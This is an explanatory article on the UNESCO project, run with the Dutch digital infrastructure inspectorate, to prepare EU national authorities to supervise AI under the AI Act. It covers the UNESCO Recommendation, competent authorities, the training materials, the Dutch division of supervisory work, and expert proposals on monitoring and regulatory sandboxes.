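# UNESCO under Audrey Azoulay and the supervision of AI by national authorities

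## The Recommendation, the AI Act and how the project was set up

"Supervising AI by Competent Authorities" was a project to prepare national regulators in the European Union to check whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems meet the rules and to act when they do not. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, carried it out with a government inspectorate, the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, or RDI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, paid for it. The partners announced the project in The Hague on 5 October 2023, while Audrey Azoulay was UNESCO's Director-General, and the work ran from December 2023 to December 2025.

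The project brought together a non-binding standard and a binding law. UNESCO's member states adopted the standard, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) ("the Recommendation"), in November 2021, and UNESCO published it as a booklet the following year. The law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), applies throughout the EU and requires every member state to name public bodies to enforce it. In October 2023 the AI Act was still a proposal, so the regulators began preparing for it before its wording was final.

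### What the Recommendation contains

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete, covering proportionality and the avoidance of harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, accountability, public literacy, and the participation of many groups in governance. Under these principles, life and death decisions should stay with humans, and it should always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, be able to get the reasons where their rights are at stake, and be able to put their case to a member of staff with the power to correct the decision.

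The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance and stewardship, data policy, development and international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health and social well-being. The governance chapter matters most for supervision. Under paragraph 55, states should investigate and redress harms from AI through "strong enforcement mechanisms", and should strengthen their institutions so that they can do so. Under paragraph 62, data protection authorities and sectoral regulators should be among the bodies that monitor the effects of AI that states acquire for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare and health care. Paragraph 64 calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency. But the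 chapter has no list of investigative powers and no scale of penalties, so it gives regulators an aim but little guidance on how to deal with a suspect AI system.

The Recommendation is also not binding. The General Conference, UNESCO's assembly of member states, adopted it on 23 November 2021 and recommended that states apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures as their constitutions allow. It states that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance, but a government that ignores this faces no sanction. Early coverage sometimes blurred the point. UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described an explicit ban on both uses. Article 5 of the AI Act does prohibit certain kinds of social scoring outright, and companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million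 or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO promised to develop two tools to help states put it into practice. One of these, the readiness assessment methodology, examines a country's laws, strategies, work plans and institutions for AI to find gaps in areas such as human rights protection and equity (Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, 2024). About 50 countries were taking part in February 2024. By June 2025, the number had passed 70, according to The Nation Thailand's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025).

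The ethical impact assessment examines a single AI system. The people carrying it out try to predict how the system will affect people's rights, vulnerable groups, working conditions and the environment, and then decide how to prevent or limit the harm. Under UNESCO's text, the assessment should include outside review and, where appropriate, be open to the public, and developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them. Public authorities should also first ask whether using AI is appropriate at all. This tool is much closer to a supervisor's daily work than the readiness assessment is, because supervisors also judge particular systems. The readiness assessment can show whether a country has institutions fit to judge them.

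### Azoulay's part

Azoulay, a former French culture minister, led UNESCO from 15 November 2017 to 15 November 2025. According to UNESCO's own account, reprinted as ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence urges human-centred governance of AI*, she launched the effort to write a global ethical framework for AI in 2018. Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance* reported that when she opened a UNESCO conference on AI principles, before the drafting began, she called the time "more than ripe" to define them. In November 2019 the General Conference formally mandated her to prepare a text, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it two years later.

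Once the Recommendation was adopted, Azoulay's public statements turned to what governments should do with it. She said at the time that the world "needs rules for artificial intelligence to benefit humanity", that states were responsible for applying the Recommendation, and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress. On 30 March 2023 she was more impatient, saying in a statement carried by Fox News that it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level". More than 1,000 experts had just called for a moratorium on new AI systems, and UNESCO was responding to their appeal, according to Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*. UNESCO argued that industry self-regulation was not enough. This argument is close to the reasoning behind the supervision project, which the partners announced six months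 later, although Azoulay spoke of strategies and regulations and did not mention supervisors.

Gabriela Ramos, then Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, spoke for UNESCO at the announcement in The Hague. Her department was UNESCO's side of the partnership. Azoulay seems to have come closest to the subject in Bangkok on 25 June 2025, when she announced a global network of AI supervisory authorities, to which the project had contributed. She also commended the Commission for joining forces with UNESCO, but Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* makes clear that this remark concerns a separate agreement to send experts to low-income countries. On the public record, Azoulay's contribution was to start the Recommendation and press states to use it, and there is no evidence that she shaped the Dutch project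 herself.

Her successor, the Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister Khaled El-Enany, won 172 of 174 votes at the General Conference in Samarkand (Smedley, 2025). He took office on 15 November 2025 (ITU, *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*), so he led UNESCO during the project's final weeks. UNESCO has remained interested in implementation since then. At its forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, Deputy Director-General Asa Regner said that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). That same week, El-Enany suggested that UNESCO could moderate the global debate on AI risks (Arab News, *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate*, 2026).

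### What a competent authority is

The Recommendation describes enforcement in general terms, while the AI Act assigns it to specific bodies called competent authorities. These are public bodies that a member state names to apply and enforce the Act within its territory. There are two kinds, and Article 70 requires each state to have at least one of each.

Some high-risk AI systems need an independent check, called a conformity assessment, before they may go on the market. A notifying authority decides which organisations are competent to carry out these checks, notifies the Commission of them, and monitors their work. A market surveillance authority oversees AI systems that are already on the market or in use. It can demand documents from the company behind a system, investigate, and order the company to correct the system or take it off the market.

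Suppose a company develops software that looks for tumours in medical scans. An approved organisation assesses the software before hospitals can buy it, and the notifying authority is responsible for the quality of that organisation. If hospitals later find that the software misses tumours in some group of patients, the case goes to the market surveillance authority. In the UNESCO project, "supervision" mainly means the work of the market surveillance authority.

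Member states have a good deal of freedom in how they distribute the work. Huub Janssen, who was responsible for AI supervision at the RDI, compared two models in a contribution to the European Commission's *Implementing the AI Act In Practice Panel*. Spain leaned towards a single national authority, while the Netherlands gave the main role to the regulators of each sector. Janssen argued for involving sectoral regulators because nobody can judge the AI in a medical device apart from its medical context. This seems right for medical devices, but if a dozen regulators each handle AI in their own field, they all need people who understand AI, and they have to coordinate. A single authority needs to build that expertise only once, though it must then borrow knowledge of medicine or finance from elsewhere. The Dutch choice helps to explain why training and coordination took up so much of what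 followed.

The two countries also differed over regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a developer tests an AI system with guidance from a regulator. Janssen described the Spanish sandbox as a legal framework for securing conformity with the rules. The Dutch plan was looser and paired the sandbox with a service centre for AI. (The Recommendation encourages sandboxes as well, but largely as a way of trying out laws before a state adopts them.)

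### Why the RDI asked for help

Janssen also chaired the European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI, an informal group of national supervisors. According to the Dutch IT trade magazine Computable, the RDI had led the group since 2020, and the group worked with the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on how governments could develop laws and supervision for trustworthy AI. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. Janssen explained that the supervisors started early because AI was already in products and services they had to supervise under other laws, including the EU's rules on medical devices, data protection and network security. For the same reason, he warned against treating the AI Act as their whole task.

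The group had no settled way of working. Janssen acknowledged this at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Slovenia in February 2024, where he spoke about a parallel Dutch working group of competent authorities. *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle*, published by Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation (2024), quotes him as saying, "We don't know exactly where we are going." The members knew only that they had to move quickly, and they were learning mainly by doing.

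The RDI therefore asked the Commission for help in setting up a system of governance and supervision for AI applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports the Netherlands in setting up national Artificial Intelligence supervision system* (2023). The Commission said the RDI needed help because AI was developing faster than the rules for controlling its safety and ethics, and that authorities across the EU had the same difficulty. The money came from the Technical Support Instrument, the Commission's main programme for giving member states expert help with reforms. Together with its predecessor, the programme had supported more than 1,500 projects since 2017. The Commission did not state the cost of the Dutch project in its announcement or in its later account.

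In the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure's *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), Angeline van Dijk, the RDI's Inspector General, gave her reasons for having UNESCO, which enforces no AI law, advise the authorities that do. She valued the Recommendation for weighing technological opportunities against human rights, security, energy and climate goals. UNESCO could also offer practical experience, as it was then helping more than fifty countries apply the Recommendation. In return, it stood to gain material for judging how ready institutions elsewhere were to govern AI. Ramos told Toby Sterling of Reuters that the lessons would inform discussions "everywhere around the world".

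### Tasks, phases and dates

UNESCO took on five tasks. It would report on how authorities in Europe and beyond were supervising AI, develop case studies and discuss them with the working groups, and compile best practices and train officials in them. It would also set out options for how competent authorities could organise supervision, and then help them carry out the resulting recommendations. The partners planned to reassess the last task twelve months after the launch.

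The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), the project's main beneficiary, was to put UNESCO in touch with competent authorities in other EU countries, comment on drafts, help to organise meetings and promote the results. DG Reform, the Commission's department for structural reform, was to provide the support through its programme and help to extend the project to other interested member states. Because the RDI already chaired the European Working Group, a project for one country had a European reach from the start. This arrangement probably also made UNESCO's view of European practice depend a good deal on one regulator's contacts.

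The plan had three phases, which ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) describes:

- a study of the current state of AI supervision in the EU and beyond, ending in a comprehensive report;
- training and other capacity building around case studies, including work on how tools such as the ethical impact assessment could help competent authorities;
- a consultation with a wide range of interested groups, ending in recommendations on how to organise supervision and what it requires.

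The planners tied the Recommendation to enforcement most directly in the second phase, where they meant to test whether a voluntary method could help officials with legal powers. The plan has no separate phase for UNESCO's fifth task, helping authorities to carry out the recommendations. The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*, written after the work had ended, contains the same sequence of mapping, capacity building and consultation.

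Accounts differ on when the project began, mostly because several events could count as its start. On 5 October 2023 the partners formalised their cooperation and announced it in The Hague, where UNESCO and the RDI also held a first meeting with national working groups. UNESCO supported the authorities from December 2023 to December 2025. The European Commission dates the launch event, also in The Hague, to March 2024, which may be why the ITU volume lists 2024 as the starting year.

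The EU adopted the AI Act later than the partners had expected. Nathalie Berger, the head of DG Reform, told Sterling in October 2023 that it would pass that year and take another two years to come into full force. It passed in 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year, eight months after UNESCO began its support.

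## How the project tied the Recommendation to enforcement

The project connected the Recommendation to enforcement through the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. The Act gives them duties to check, powers to investigate and penalties to impose. Through training, UNESCO tried to bring the Recommendation's values, and its way of assessing what an AI system does to people, into how officials use their powers. No authority in the EU can fine a company for breaching the Recommendation itself, and the project did not change that.

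When an official has doubts about an AI system, a broad assessment of the kind UNESCO recommends can help the official work out who might be harmed and how. The official then has to find a duty in the AI Act that covers the harm before demanding evidence or ordering a correction. Without such a duty, the finding has no legal force, though it may be worth raising with the developer.

Some of the Recommendation's principles have close counterparts in the AI Act. Article 14, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Other principles have hardly any counterpart. The Recommendation lists a flourishing environment among its values, but Article 95 of the Act leaves the environmental impact of AI systems largely to voluntary codes of conduct. An official who finds that a system wastes energy cannot use the Act to make its operator use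 less.

The Recommendation probably matters most where the AI Act is binding but vague. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative", and somebody has to decide what is sufficient. Technical standards should eventually settle many such questions, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets a harmonised European standard. But the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Until the others arrive, officials have to rely more on their own judgement, which training can influence. Training cannot extend the law, though, because a company can challenge a fine in court, and the court will apply the AI Act.

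### The training and its materials

UNESCO wrote up its survey of AI supervision in the EU and beyond as a "Global Landscape" report. It also trained officials in person, both at European events and in individual countries. The European Commission lists the materials in its account of the finished project:

- three case studies, on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, a modular chatbot for the public sector, and transparency labels under Article 50 of the AI Act;
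- two longer use-case documents for training sessions, in English, French and Spanish;
- a map of the steps involved in complying with the AI Act;
- a board game, *Red Flag Rising*;
- a training toolkit;
- eight specialised modules, which carry the names of both UNESCO and CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The case studies call for different kinds of work. Under Article 50, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. An official can often check this by using the product. To judge an algorithm that determines benefits, the official needs to know what data the developer used, how often it is wrong, and for whom. Two of the three cases also concern AI in the public sector, where the supervisor may have to investigate another part of the state.

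### An illustration: an algorithm for unemployment benefits

This illustration has the same subject as UNESCO's first case study, but its facts are invented and its reasoning comes from the AI Act and the Recommendation.

In a hypothetical case, a national employment agency buys a system that predicts which claimants are not entitled to unemployment benefit. Such a tool is realistic, since the OECD paper *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* lists determining eligibility and identifying undue payments among the uses of AI in this field. The paper also finds that AI may help benefits to arrive on time and reach more of the people entitled to them. The agency tests the system on 10,000 past claims, and it wrongly flags 270 of them, or 2.7 per cent. It wrongly flags 90 of the 1,000 seasonal workers in the sample, or 9 per cent, compared with 180 of the other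 9,000 claimants, or 2 per cent.

A supervisor first has to establish that the AI Act covers the system. This system meets the law's definition of AI because it learned its patterns from earlier cases, whereas a program that only applies a formula written by officials probably would not. It is also high-risk, because Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

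Most of the duties apply to the provider, the company that developed the system. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It also checks its own compliance before selling the system, because among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The market surveillance authority may therefore be the first independent body to examine a benefits algorithm.

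As the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the agency has duties under Articles 26 and 27. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and tell claimants that the system is used in decisions about them. Before it starts using the system, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes how it will use the system, whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, and what the agency will do if that harm occurs. The agency then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Pavlidis and Kastanas, 2026) examines how duties like these interact with older principles of administrative law, including the duty to state reasons. An agency that cannot explain why it refused a claim may also breach those principles.

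If this happened in the Netherlands, the case would go to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), under the government's current plan. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach could complain to it. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. The AI Act allows access to source code only when documents and tests have not been enough. With the data, the AP could repeat the comparison between seasonal workers and everyone else.

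If the national authority found a breach, it could order a correction or withdrawal, and the provider would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The agency might not be fined, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The legal survey *European Union* (2026) notes that the AI Act sanctions private and public bodies differently.

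An ethical impact assessment overlaps with the fundamental rights assessment but starts earlier, with the question of whether to use AI. In this case, more caseworkers might do the job better than AI. The outside reviewers might also suggest that the agency talk to seasonal workers before it buys anything.

The two assessments could also differ on the 9 per cent error rate. Seasonal work is not in itself a prohibited ground of discrimination in EU law, so the provider could argue that this is not a bias it had to remove. Its case would be weaker if most of the seasonal workers were foreign nationals. UNESCO's method covers vulnerable groups in general, so it should reveal the difference either way. But to act on it, the AP would still have to show that the provider's data or risk management fell short of the AI Act.

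### What the Commission's figures measure

The European Commission reports that more than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states took part in the training in person, and the eight modules drew more than 200 registrations. Of the participants who gave feedback, 97 per cent said the training met their needs and expectations, and all said the case exercises improved their understanding of key concepts.

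These figures measure attendance and satisfaction. The Commission does not say how many people responded, and it mentions no test of what participants could do before and after the training. People can feel they understand a concept and still struggle to apply it to a disputed case. The scale was also modest, since 700 people spread evenly across 15 countries is about 47 per country, or four or five per body in a country with ten supervisory bodies.

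Enforcement could be measured by counting the complaints that authorities handled, the systems they examined and the corrections they ordered. When the project ended in December 2025, most of the duties that officials had trained to enforce did not yet apply, so it would be unfair to expect much enforcement by then.

### Which duties apply at the end of 2026

Many still do not. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late and partly because national supervision was being set up slowly. The rules for Annex III, which cover the benefits algorithm, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The table shows the main dates after the change.

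| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions, such as certain kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, national governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins for the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Added prohibitions; machine-readable marking by certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 |
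| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The added prohibitions have only just taken effect. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

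National supervisors can therefore now act mainly on prohibited practices and a lack of transparency. They share the work with two EU bodies, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

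Officials can immediately use UNESCO's case study on transparency labels and at least part of the one on chatbots. Those who studied the third case, the benefits algorithm, will have waited at least two years by the time they can enforce the high-risk duties it involves, and some will have changed jobs. The wait may be longer for older systems, since the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. UNESCO's support also ended seven months before the omnibus became law, so participants learned a timetable that has since changed.

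### Which countries have named their authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their competent authorities, and most were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national law and 13 had not announced their authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight countries. The list marked three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

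On 17 June 2026, an EU-wide table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI development, showed that nine states had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve were partway there, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated none. Several member states had still not appointed authorities when the omnibus appeared in late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name a market surveillance authority.

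A country can be among the nine and still have no supervisor for some duties. Denmark named three authorities in a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, when the transparency duties began to apply, the responsible ministry said it was still working on who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The earlier law apparently did not cover these duties, and the government's bill to set up the supervision lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Johan Busse, the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that citizens who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Danish industry also objected, because companies had to follow the rules without an authority to advise them.

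*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping from September 2026, gives a more hopeful impression. It found 72 regulatory bodies with AI Act responsibilities in 30 European countries, and about two-thirds of the countries divide the work among several existing regulators. But it seems to include bodies that governments only expected to appoint, since it lists authorities for Austria and Belgium, where the Future of Life Institute had found no formal appointment in June.

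These counts don't measure whether an authority has enough staff to do its job. The AI Act requires adequate money, people and technical resources, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that limited staff and budgets have hampered enforcement. The Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

### How the Netherlands divided the work

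The Netherlands, the project's home country, is among those late in designating their authorities. The *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a government letter to the lower house of parliament dated 20 April 2026, proposes ten market surveillance authorities and largely follows advice from the RDI and the AP.

A regulator that already knows a field would supervise AI there too. The health inspectorate would cover medical devices, the central bank and the financial markets authority would cover financial firms, and the RDI would cover radio equipment and share critical infrastructure with the transport inspectorate. The AP would cover most of the rest: nearly all the prohibitions and transparency duties, and most of Annex III, including education, employment, policing, migration and public benefits. The government wanted to avoid duplicating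 expertise across many regulators.

So the plan is a compromise between the two models that Janssen had compared, with sectoral regulators for some fields and one central authority for many others. This may be why Cabas Arráiz calls the Dutch model centralised while the Future of Life Institute calls it decentralised.

The RDI would also be the national contact point and would coordinate the ten authorities together with the AP. But under this division the AP would normally handle the subjects of all three UNESCO case studies, although the RDI was the project's main beneficiary. This mismatch matters less because the training was also open to the Dutch working group of competent authorities, and because the RDI, as a coordinator, can pass on what it learned. But for the cases UNESCO chose, the value of the training in the Netherlands depends a good deal on how much of it reaches the AP.

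In April the ten authorities still had no formal powers under the AI Act. The government first had to consult the public, find the money, obtain advice from the Council of State and get a bill through both houses of parliament. It had accepted that the law would probably be late so that it could design the system carefully. Companies must obey the AI Act in the meantime, since it applies directly in every member state. The AP can already use data protection law against an algorithm that processes personal data unlawfully, so a Dutch version of the benefits agency would be under some supervision today.

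### Uneven enforcement

If some countries have working supervisors and others do not, a company that sells an unlabelled chatbot across the EU might be investigated in one country but not in another. Marcelin reports that researchers see such uneven enforcement as a possible consequence of leaving most of the work to the member states. EU data protection law also relies on national authorities, but it requires them to cooperate on cross-border cases through a common procedure. Under the AI Act, the European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, can only advise and coordinate.

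Shared training should help with one cause of the problem, that officials may read the same words differently. If people from 15 countries work through the same benefits case, they are more likely to ask a provider for the same documents and to agree on what counts as poor data. They also get to know each other, which makes it easier to call one another when a product causes trouble in two countries at once. This seems especially valuable while most technical standards are missing.

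But training does little about the other causes, such as national laws that haven't been passed, inspectors who haven't been hired, and the question of whether a country may fine its own employment agency. Most of the differences between member states in 2026 are of this kind, and the Commission has preferred to address them by centralising supervision. Its original omnibus proposal, in November 2025, would have given the AI Office supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

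UNESCO or the Commission could test how much the training reduces differences in interpretation. They could give officials from several countries the same case file before and after a course, and see whether their conclusions move closer together.

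## The expert meetings and the methods of supervision they proposed

Training can help officials apply the AI Act to a case, but authorities also need ways to find out what an AI system is doing. UNESCO held two expert roundtables on this in Paris in 2025 and published a report with proposals that November.

### The roundtables in Paris

The first roundtable took place at UNESCO's headquarters on 28 May 2025. UNESCO's *Expert Roundtable* (2025) says the aim was to tackle the practical difficulties of supervision under the AI Act and related laws. *Expert Roundtable on AI for Competent Authorities* (2025), an announcement by the Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI, says the organisers wanted an exchange between peers. Panellists were to open each session briefly, after which anyone could speak.

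The programme, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), has five themed sessions and a sixth for conclusions. The planned speakers were:

- on building capacity: John Derksen, the RDI's Deputy Inspector General, and Judit Rozsa of SG REFORM, the Commission's reform department;
- on how to organise an authority: Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, Thomas Nortvedt of the Nordic-Baltic regulators' group Nobareg, and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, with Janssen in the chair;
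- on sandboxes and other testing: Bertrand de la Chapelle of the Datasphere Initiative, Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, Lucas Anjos of Brazil's data protection authority, Håkan Burden of the Swedish research institute RISE, Fabio Seferi of the EU sandbox project EUSAiR, and Lauriane Aufrant of NoLeFa, a pilot for EU testing facilities;
- on innovation through supervision: Meindert Kamphuis of the RDI, Hans Hedin of the Swedish telecoms regulator, and Tereza Zoumpalova of The Future Society, a nonprofit;
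- on coordination between sectors: Marc Rotenberg of CAIDP, Maria Avramidou of the European Data Protection Supervisor, and Thomas Giacoletto of SG REFORM.

Sandboxes got two hours, more than any other subject.

The second roundtable included practical exercises on risk mapping, evaluation, benchmarking, cybersecurity, dealing with companies, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. UNESCO lists these subjects in its podcast series *Hands-On AI Supervision*, which has an episode of about half an hour on each. The podcast's description has no date, but the meeting was almost certainly the one that Mantelero (2025), in *Expert Roundtable on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities*, places at UNESCO in Paris on 30 September.

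Alessandro Mantelero, of the Politecnico di Torino, spoke there on impact assessment. In his view, a supervisor can learn from an assessment what problems a system raised, how the developer dealt with them, and when to repeat the assessment. Participants asked how to organise the procedure inside an authority, whom to involve and what skills it takes. These basic questions suggest that many authorities were still working out how to begin.

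UNESCO and the RDI also held a closing conference. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), which grew out of the May meeting, is the main written record of the experts' ideas. Its eight chapters give their authors' views, which UNESCO says are not necessarily its own and do not commit it. The proposals are therefore not UNESCO or EU policy, although the EU paid for the report.

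### Watching how a system behaves

Zandermann's chapter contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers can specify a machine in detail and trace the cause of a failure, so inspectors can check it against a standard. An AI system learns its behaviour from data, and even its developers often cannot predict what it will do in a new setting. A certificate therefore cannot guarantee that the system will still be safe a year later. Zandermann wants authorities to monitor systems continuously while people use them, and to work out what the systems' behaviour means in law. He calls this "interpretative supervision".

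He also advises supervisors not to rely on research that tries to explain a neural network by examining its internal parts. One technique, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision. Researchers found that the maps looked almost the same for untrained networks as for trained ones, so they could hardly be showing the model's reasoning. Supervisors can still learn a good deal by testing a system from the outside. To find out whether a lending system discriminates, they can look at whom it refuses, then change one fact about an applicant and see whether the decision changes.

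The case for continuous observation is stronger for some systems than for others. Many do not learn between updates, so checking them after each update might catch most of their problems. But the conditions in which a system is used can change between updates. An algorithm that predicts who is entitled to unemployment benefit, for example, could become less accurate in a recession. That is a good reason to check its results regularly, but monthly figures might be enough.

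The framework is called OBSERVE, after the initials of its seven parts.

| Part | What the authority would do | Example or precedent in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory units | Employ technical, legal and subject experts who interpret warning signs and can open an investigation or suspend a system | A financial regulator that notices a change in loan approvals (hypothetical) |
| Behavioural monitoring | Receive periodic or continuous data from high-risk systems, such as measures of fairness and reliability | Central banks' real-time indicators of financial stress |
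| Stakeholder networks | Ask doctors, teachers, social scientists and others what a system's outputs mean in practice | UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders |
| Evidence libraries | Record failures, what the authority did about them and whether it worked | The World Health Organization's database of more than 30 million reports of adverse drug reactions |
| Responsive frameworks | Run sandboxes and stress tests, and adjust the level of scrutiny to the risk | The European Central Bank's stress tests |
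| Value integration | Use ethical impact assessments and give people ways to challenge decisions | The Recommendation and the OECD's AI principles |
| Early warning systems | Scan research, patents and investment for new capabilities | The Emerging Technology Observatory in the United States |

Most of these precedents come from outside AI supervision. They show that regulators can use such methods for banks or medicines, but Zandermann names no authority that has tried the whole framework on AI.

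Behavioural monitoring would probably be the hardest part to introduce, because it depends on data that companies hold. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor their own high-risk systems after putting them on the market, but not to send the authority a constant stream of data. An authority can request records, but a permanent feed would need the company's agreement or a new legal duty. Zandermann acknowledges that companies may withhold technical information and expects authorities to negotiate over access. He does not say what they should do if negotiation fails.

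He proposes that small authorities build the framework in steps. A new authority could appoint one person to lead its work on AI, keep a simple library of cases and join an international network of peers. A mid-level authority could add a small observatory unit, basic monitoring tools and groups of outside experts. Well-funded authorities could monitor systems in real time, run regular stress tests and lead international work on early warnings.

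The first step seems realistic even for an office with a few staff. But an authority at that stage would still depend largely on complaints, documents and occasional checks, the kind of supervision Zandermann considers inadequate. OBSERVE is therefore a long-term plan for many authorities, and they need other methods in the meantime.

### Testing AI systems in sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a supervisor examine a system closely before it reaches the market. Under the AI Act, the developer and the authority agree on a plan for a limited period, and the plan may include tests in real conditions. A developer who keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act, but remains liable for any damage.

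In UNESCO's report, Seferi, Antonino Rotolo and Marco Billi, who work on EUSAiR, propose a seven-step process, from a first assessment to follow-up and reporting. European Digital Innovation Hubs, which already advise small companies, would screen applicants first and pass on only those whose system is mature enough and raises a real regulatory question. The maturity scale has nine levels, from a basic idea to a system proven in use. A company could get guidance from level 2 or 3, test in real conditions from level 4, and prepare for a conformity assessment from level 5 or 6.

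At each gate between stages, the authority would decide whether the system could move to the next stage. It would need technical documents and test results, and under the proposal it would also consider the company's funding and market prospects. This could save staff from spending months on a product that never reaches the market, although few regulators employ people who can judge a business plan.

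Much of the testing would happen at facilities that the EU already supports, so a small authority would not have to buy its own equipment. However, the specialised testing facilities cover only four sectors, and the authors found no organisation in the EU's network that helps sandbox participants to comply with other laws or deal with data protection authorities. National authorities will have to develop that expertise themselves. The authors base their proposals on a comparison of services and on feedback from interested groups, and they give no results from completed sandboxes.

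Anjos writes about Brazil, where the central bank and the data protection authority (ANPD) have set up sandboxes. In its first round, the central bank approved only seven of 52 proposals. Anjos thinks this may show a gap between the promise of sandboxes and what institutions can manage, though strict selection could also explain the figure.

Anjos mainly discusses why civil servants resist experiments. An official who approves an unusual test may be blamed or even held liable if it goes wrong, and gains little if it goes well. Anjos considers this caution reasonable. He thinks the law should give authorities explicit permission to experiment, protect officials who act in good faith from personal liability, and make clear to everyone in advance what would end a test.

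The ANPD designed its AI sandbox with the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, and received 71 contributions to a public consultation. It rejects applicants that do not work on making algorithms more transparent. Participants attend training before testing begins. The ANPD limited the pilot to three participants over twenty months, which Anjos considers sensible given how much supervision each one needs. At that pace, an authority would take on about two companies a year, which is too few to supervise a whole market, although it could still learn about AI from the sandbox.

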